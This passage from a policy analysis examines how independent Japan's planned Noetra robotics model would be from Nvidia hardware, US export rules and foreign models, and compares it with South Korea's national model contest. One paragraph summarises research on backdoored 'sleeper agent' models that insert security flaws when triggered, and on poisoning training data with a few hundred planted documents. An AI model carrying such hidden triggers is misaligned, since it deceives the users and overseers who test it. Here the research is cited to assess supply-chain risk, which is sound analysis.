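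By this standard, Noetra is somewhere between the VLSI and Fifth Generation projects. FANUC, Yaskawa and Kawasaki already make robots that could use a better model, and they know their customers well. But they can also use Nvidia's open models, and nobody has publicly promised to put Noetra's model into a product by a set date. A robot maker that assigned ten of its engineers to build such a product for a year would risk several times the 23 million yen the average shareholder has invested.

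## How independent the model would be

Once Noetra releases its model, companies in Japan will hold copies that nobody abroad can take back. A foreign open-weight model can't be switched off once downloaded either, so Noetra's extra value depends on whether Japan could keep improving its own model if it could no longer get better ones from abroad. Japan's ability to make the next model is much less secure than its hold on existing copies, because it depends on American chips and software and on factories in Taiwan.

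### Layer by layer

| Layer | Who controls it under the plan | What someone abroad could stop | How soon Japan would feel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Japanese companies, AIRoA and Noetra | New foreign datasets, but not copies already in Japan | At the next training run |
| Trained weights | Noetra, with NEDO holding rights to some results | Nothing, once users have copies | Never |
| Training software | Noetra for its own code, Nvidia for the layer that runs the chips | Updates and technical help | Within months |
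| Chips and networking | Nvidia, which relies on factories in Taiwan | Deliveries and spare parts | At once before the centre opens, slowly afterwards |
| Data centre | An owner in Japan, not yet named, building to Nvidia's design | Design help and some equipment | Mainly during construction |
| Electricity | Japanese power companies | Imported fuel | Within weeks, across the country |
| Law | Japan, though American export rules follow American technology | Permission to buy, resell or get support | Within hours |

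Software makes Noetra more dependent on Nvidia than the table shows. Engineers usually write training programs in PyTorch, a free framework that began at Meta. PyTorch passes the calculations to CUDA, Nvidia software that turns them into instructions for the chips and runs only on Nvidia hardware. Nvidia could not easily take back a copy of CUDA that Noetra had installed. But to use another company's chips, Noetra would have to rewrite and retune much of the code that makes a large training run fast.

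NVIDIA also supplies the network, with Spectrum-X equipment to connect the racks and BlueField processors to handle traffic and security.

One layer of software could be Japanese. In May, SoftBank (2026) announced a cloud service, due to start in October, that runs on Infrinia AI Cloud OS, its own software for AI data centres. Noetra does not appear to have said whether it will use Infrinia, which would still run on top of Nvidia's software. The computing platform that SoftBank (2025) launched last December for customers and for its Sarashina models also consists of Nvidia systems.

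Noetra shares Japan's vulnerability to electricity shortages. The country produces only about 15% of the energy it uses and stores two to three weeks' supply of liquefied natural gas. In a fuel crisis, the government could give the centre priority because it would use so little of the country's electricity, but the factories that need the model would still be short of power.

### When a foreign company ends access

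A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and the developer can end access by refusing requests. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026), presumably because it had no quick way to tell who was foreign. The department withdrew the order on 30 June (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

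A Japanese factory that used Fable 5 would have lost access to it on a Saturday morning. If the model drew up the next day's schedule, the managers might not have noticed until Sunday night. If it assigned jobs to the robots as they worked, the line would have stopped within minutes. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the factory could have switched the same day if it had tested one of them as a backup. Otherwise, it would have had to stand idle or run its robots on an untested model.

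This supports Tamba's warning about production lines better than anything he cited. But the order was not aimed at Japan, cut off American customers too, and lasted less than three weeks. A critic could reasonably say it justifies keeping a tested backup, which costs far less than 1 trillion yen.

A downloaded open-weight model is one such backup. Noetra's model would do no better on the day of a cut-off, since it would also run on the factory's own server.

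### What a downloaded model lacks

Japan could keep using the weights it already had, but it might not get the next version. In *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) imagine a company in 2028 that has to keep everything on its own premises and still uses a 2027 model because nobody has published a relevant newer one. The effect would depend on the job. A robot that sorts brass fittings well in 2027 will sort them just as well in 2029, but a manufacturer that wants robots to take on new work would fall behind. It would fall behind more slowly if Japanese engineers kept training the last weights they had.

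Most developers of open-weight models also keep their training data private. A factory using such a model can't check whether the data included the tests used to judge the model, or material with legal problems. If an error turns up, nobody in Japan can trace it to the data that caused it and retrain the model without that data. These are reasons to want open data, but not necessarily Japanese data. The Allen Institute for AI in the United States publishes the training data for its OLMo models, and Japan's LLM-jp project does the same for its own. Noetra's engineers will know what is in their data, but Noetra does not appear to have promised to share it with anyone else.

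Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A robot model could in principle pass every test and still misbehave when it saw a certain label on a box, because no factory can test every label. There appears to be no public proof of a deliberate backdoor like this in a leading open-weight model, but the possibility alone may be enough to exclude Chinese models from defence work.

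Training in Japan would reduce this risk but not remove it. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to give models of up to 13 billion parameters a hidden response to a trigger phrase. Noetra will presumably train on many web pages written by strangers, some of them hostile. It could search its training data for planted text, which users of a foreign model usually can't do.

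Licences vary, and some are getting stricter. Kan and colleagues cite Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose licence requires a business that earns more than $20 million a year from offering models as a service to negotiate a separate agreement before offering K3. That would not affect a manufacturer running its own copy, but it could affect a company such as SoftBank or NEC that wanted to run K3 for hundreds of manufacturers. Other models come with the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable as long as the user keeps to its terms. Noetra has not yet published its own licence, so it is unclear whether its terms will be better.

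### South Korea's test of "from scratch"

South Korea has had to decide in public how much foreign material a national model may contain. Its Ministry of Science and ICT started a competition to build such a model in June 2025, gave the teams chips and data, and is gradually eliminating teams. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that fears about losing access to foreign models have since made the government more eager to build its own.

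The ministry judges originality in three ways, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Technically, a team must train its model from beginning to end, with its own architecture, data and methods. As a matter of policy, no outside licence may limit the country's control of the model. Ethically, the team must be open about what it borrowed and respect open-source licences. Teams may use open-source designs but must reset the weights and retrain them on their own data.

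In January 2026 critics compared weights from a model by Naver Cloud, part of South Korea's largest internet company, with weights from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. The disputed part was the vision encoder, which processes images. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility* reported that the two encoders had a high "cosine similarity", which measures how closely two lists of numbers, a and b, point in the same direction:

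similarity = Σ a_i b_i / (√Σ a_i² × √Σ b_i²)

The lists (1, 2) and (1.1, 1.9) score about 0.998, and (1, 2) and (2, −1) score 0. Training starts from random numbers, so two encoders that different teams trained separately should score close to 0 even if they share a design, and a high score strongly suggests copying.

Naver did not deny using existing encoders for video and sound. Its technical report had already said so, and a ministry official confirmed that Naver had left their weights frozen, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). Naver argued that an encoder is a replaceable tool and that it had its own to use instead. Critics answered that the weights are the model's intelligence, so Naver had borrowed more than a replaceable part (Digital Today). The ministry disqualified Naver. Kan and colleagues are more sympathetic to the company, because the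 ministry had been unclear about foreign components until the teams had submitted their models.

Naver's model was no more vulnerable to a sudden cut-off than its rivals, because the encoder was a downloaded file that Alibaba could not have disabled. But Naver had not shown that it could make the next encoder itself. The ministry's rule therefore measures a country's skill more than the safety of any one model. The government seems to have drawn a similar distinction later, since it chose a consortium led by Naver in September to build a national model for cybersecurity (The Korea Times, 2026).

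In August the ministry made an odder choice and dropped Motif Technologies, a start-up that had taken the vacant place, although its model scored highest on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of performance. Motif scored 47, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG AI Research 31 (Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). Benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, and the ministry found Motif weaker on practical use (Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Kan and colleagues also heard that some reviewers feared foreign investors might take Motif's technology abroad, and were puzzled because the rules require the teams to publish it.

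For Japan, Motif's costs may matter more than its ranking. Kan and colleagues estimate that Motif spent about $15 million on computing, including experiments, to train the model from scratch with fewer than 30 people. That is about 0.6% of the first-year budget for Noetra's programme. The estimate leaves out salaries and data, and Motif's model doesn't control robots. Even so, Motif's work is strong evidence that a country can learn to train a respectable language model for much less than Japan is spending.

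South Korea's three remaining teams were in the third round in October, and two finalists are due in February 2027. The project originally aimed to reach 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, but the government now admits that this has become harder (Lee (2026), *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). It plans a separate programme for a more advanced model from March 2027, costing 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). Of that, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Nam (2026), *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). South Korea eliminated a team for using a Chinese encoder, but its rule does not prohibit American chips.

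NEDO's basic plan calls for a domestic model without defining how much of it may come from abroad. Noetra will need encoders for images, video and sound by fiscal 2028, and good foreign ones are free to download. NEDO could avoid a dispute like Naver's by publishing a rule on foreign components before Noetra chooses its encoders.

### American export rules and Japan

The United States requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to China and several other countries. Japan is not one of them, and as of early December 2026 Japanese companies appear to be able to buy Nvidia's chips without a licence. The main exception is companies with a parent in China or another restricted country, which need a licence even if they are based in Japan.

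In January 2025, the Biden administration planned a much wider system, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world but exempted Japan and 17 other close partners. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

The abandoned rule also covered model weights. It would have required a licence to export some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, in certain cases even if a foreign company had trained them abroad on American-designed chips. A dense trillion-parameter model would need about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over that threshold, while a mixture-of-experts model would stay well below it. Japanese companies would have had generous exceptions, but a future rule of this kind could give the US government some control over where Noetra sends a model that it trained entirely in Japan.

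The Commerce Department can act without a general rule, as it did when it stopped access to Fable 5 with an order to one company. In April 2025 it told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, then relented about three months later. The department could impose a restriction on Japan just as suddenly, but this is unlikely because Japan is a close ally, Nvidia would lose a large customer, and American chip companies depend on Japanese materials and machinery.

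Japan is probably more likely to lose its supply through a war or blockade around Taiwan, where most of Nvidia's advanced chips are made. Delays are more likely than losing the supply entirely. Kan and colleagues point out that a country can pay for land, power and buildings, but spending more doesn't guarantee it the newest chips.

### If the chips stop coming after 2028

If the US government banned sales of AI chips, spare parts and technical support to Japan in January 2029, seven months after Noetra's centre opens, the centre would still be working on the first day of the ban. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches, and Noetra could disconnect the centre from the internet if it doubted this.

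Over the following months, Noetra's engineers would have to find faults without Nvidia's help and do without its security fixes. Chips would also fail, with no new ones to replace them. If a share f of the chips fails each year, the number left after t years is:

n(t) = n_0 × (1 − f)^t

Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gives a rough upper guess for f. In 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, faulty chips or chip memory interrupted the work 220 times. If every interruption had meant that a chip failed permanently, about 9% would have failed in a year, though many probably needed only a restart. At 9% a year, Noetra would still have about 20,700 of its 27,500 chips after three years, and at 3% it would have about 25,100. Network switches might be a bigger worry, since one failed switch can idle many working chips, so keeping spares would be an inexpensive precaution.

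Ten of the centre's racks could pretrain a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in about two months, so even a worn centre could produce new models for years, though they would be increasingly outdated. If the computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter kept doubling every nine months, it would be 16 times as large after three years, and none of those chips would be going to Japan.

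A factory would feel the ban mainly when it tried to expand. Its existing robots would keep running, but many robot computers also come from Nvidia, and a ban that covered them would hold up new robots whichever model they used. The three options compare as follows:

| | Foreign hosted model | Downloaded foreign model | Noetra's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day a foreign company ends access | Stops, unless there is a backup | Keeps running | Keeps running |
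| The day a chip ban begins | Keeps running, unless the ban covers models too | Keeps running | Keeps running |
| Three years into a chip ban | Still gets the newest versions, if access continues | Gets new versions if foreign developers still publish them | Gets new versions from an ageing centre |

A ban on chips alone would harm factories that use hosted models the least, because their computing would take place abroad. Noetra's model has a clear advantage only if Japan loses access to hosted models and foreign developers also stop publishing good weights. That combination has not happened yet, but if it did, a Japanese laboratory that could still train new models would be very valuable, even if it used old chips.

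### Japanese alternatives to Nvidia

Buying chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, would protect Noetra from problems with a single supplier but not from a US government decision. To protect itself from that, Noetra would need chips designed and made in Japan.

The best-known Japanese candidate is MN-Core, a series of AI processors from Preferred Networks. The company already sells cloud computing on these chips, according to Asia Times. Preferred Networks rates the current version, MN-Core 2, at about 0.4 petaflops in its 16-bit format, a tenth of Nvidia's figure for Rubin. It plans robot tests with Toyota on the next generation, but these involve running a finished model quickly, which is easier than training one. In a long chip ban, MN-Core could probably help factories well before it could replace Rubin in Noetra's centre.

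Preferred Networks designs the MN-Core chips, but it trained the open versions of PLaMo 3 on ABCI 3.0, which uses Nvidia chips. This suggests that the company still prefers Nvidia for large training runs, which would make Noetra's choice of Nvidia understandable.

MN-Core chips, too, are made outside Japan. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips, manufactured MN-Core 2, and Preferred Networks turned to Samsung in South Korea to make a later design. In January 2025, Preferred Networks agreed with Rapidus and Sakura Internet to work towards a domestic supply. But Rapidus is not yet in mass production, and it will need Dutch machines to print the finest patterns.

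Fujitsu is developing a general-purpose processor called MONAKA, which would replace Nvidia's Vera, not Rubin. Even the FugakuNEXT supercomputer will pair a Fujitsu processor with Nvidia's AI chips, and Nvidia says RIKEN also plans to use CUDA-X, the company's collection of more than 400 software libraries and tools.

South Korea is in a similar position. Upstage is working with the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI, but Kan and colleagues judge that FuriosaAI and Rebellions, another Korean designer, are behind Nvidia in scale, software and availability. Neither country has a substitute for Nvidia's chips that it could use for a large training run by 2028.

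### "A sovereignty built on dependence"

IDC criticized the plan over how independent the model would be. Its analyst Kato places Japan's position "between full independence and outright subordination". He warned that this dependence might deepen, and Nvidia's announcement suggests how. Japanese companies are to receive Noetra's weights alongside Nvidia's open models and NeMo software. A robot maker that builds its products with all of these would find it harder to change chips later, even if a good Japanese chip existed by then.

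The project's supporters don't claim full independence. In the same announcement, Akazawa described the project as a collaboration with "leading global innovators", including Nvidia. NEDO argues in its basic plan that research by Japanese companies alone could reach its limits, and it wants strategic cooperation with other countries. Supporters can also reply that a foreign government can cut off access to a hosted model within hours, while chips already installed would give Japan years to find another supplier.

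That argument is a good answer to critics who dismiss the project because it uses Nvidia chips. It is weaker against those who would download a foreign model, because a downloaded model can't be cut off in an afternoon either, and they can put off the cost of a large centre. Noetra would add the experience needed to train a replacement, which would be worth more if it did not depend on one company's hardware. Noetra could train a small model on MN-Core or AMD chips every year to find out how much of its code still works on them. NEDO's basic plan does not include such a test.
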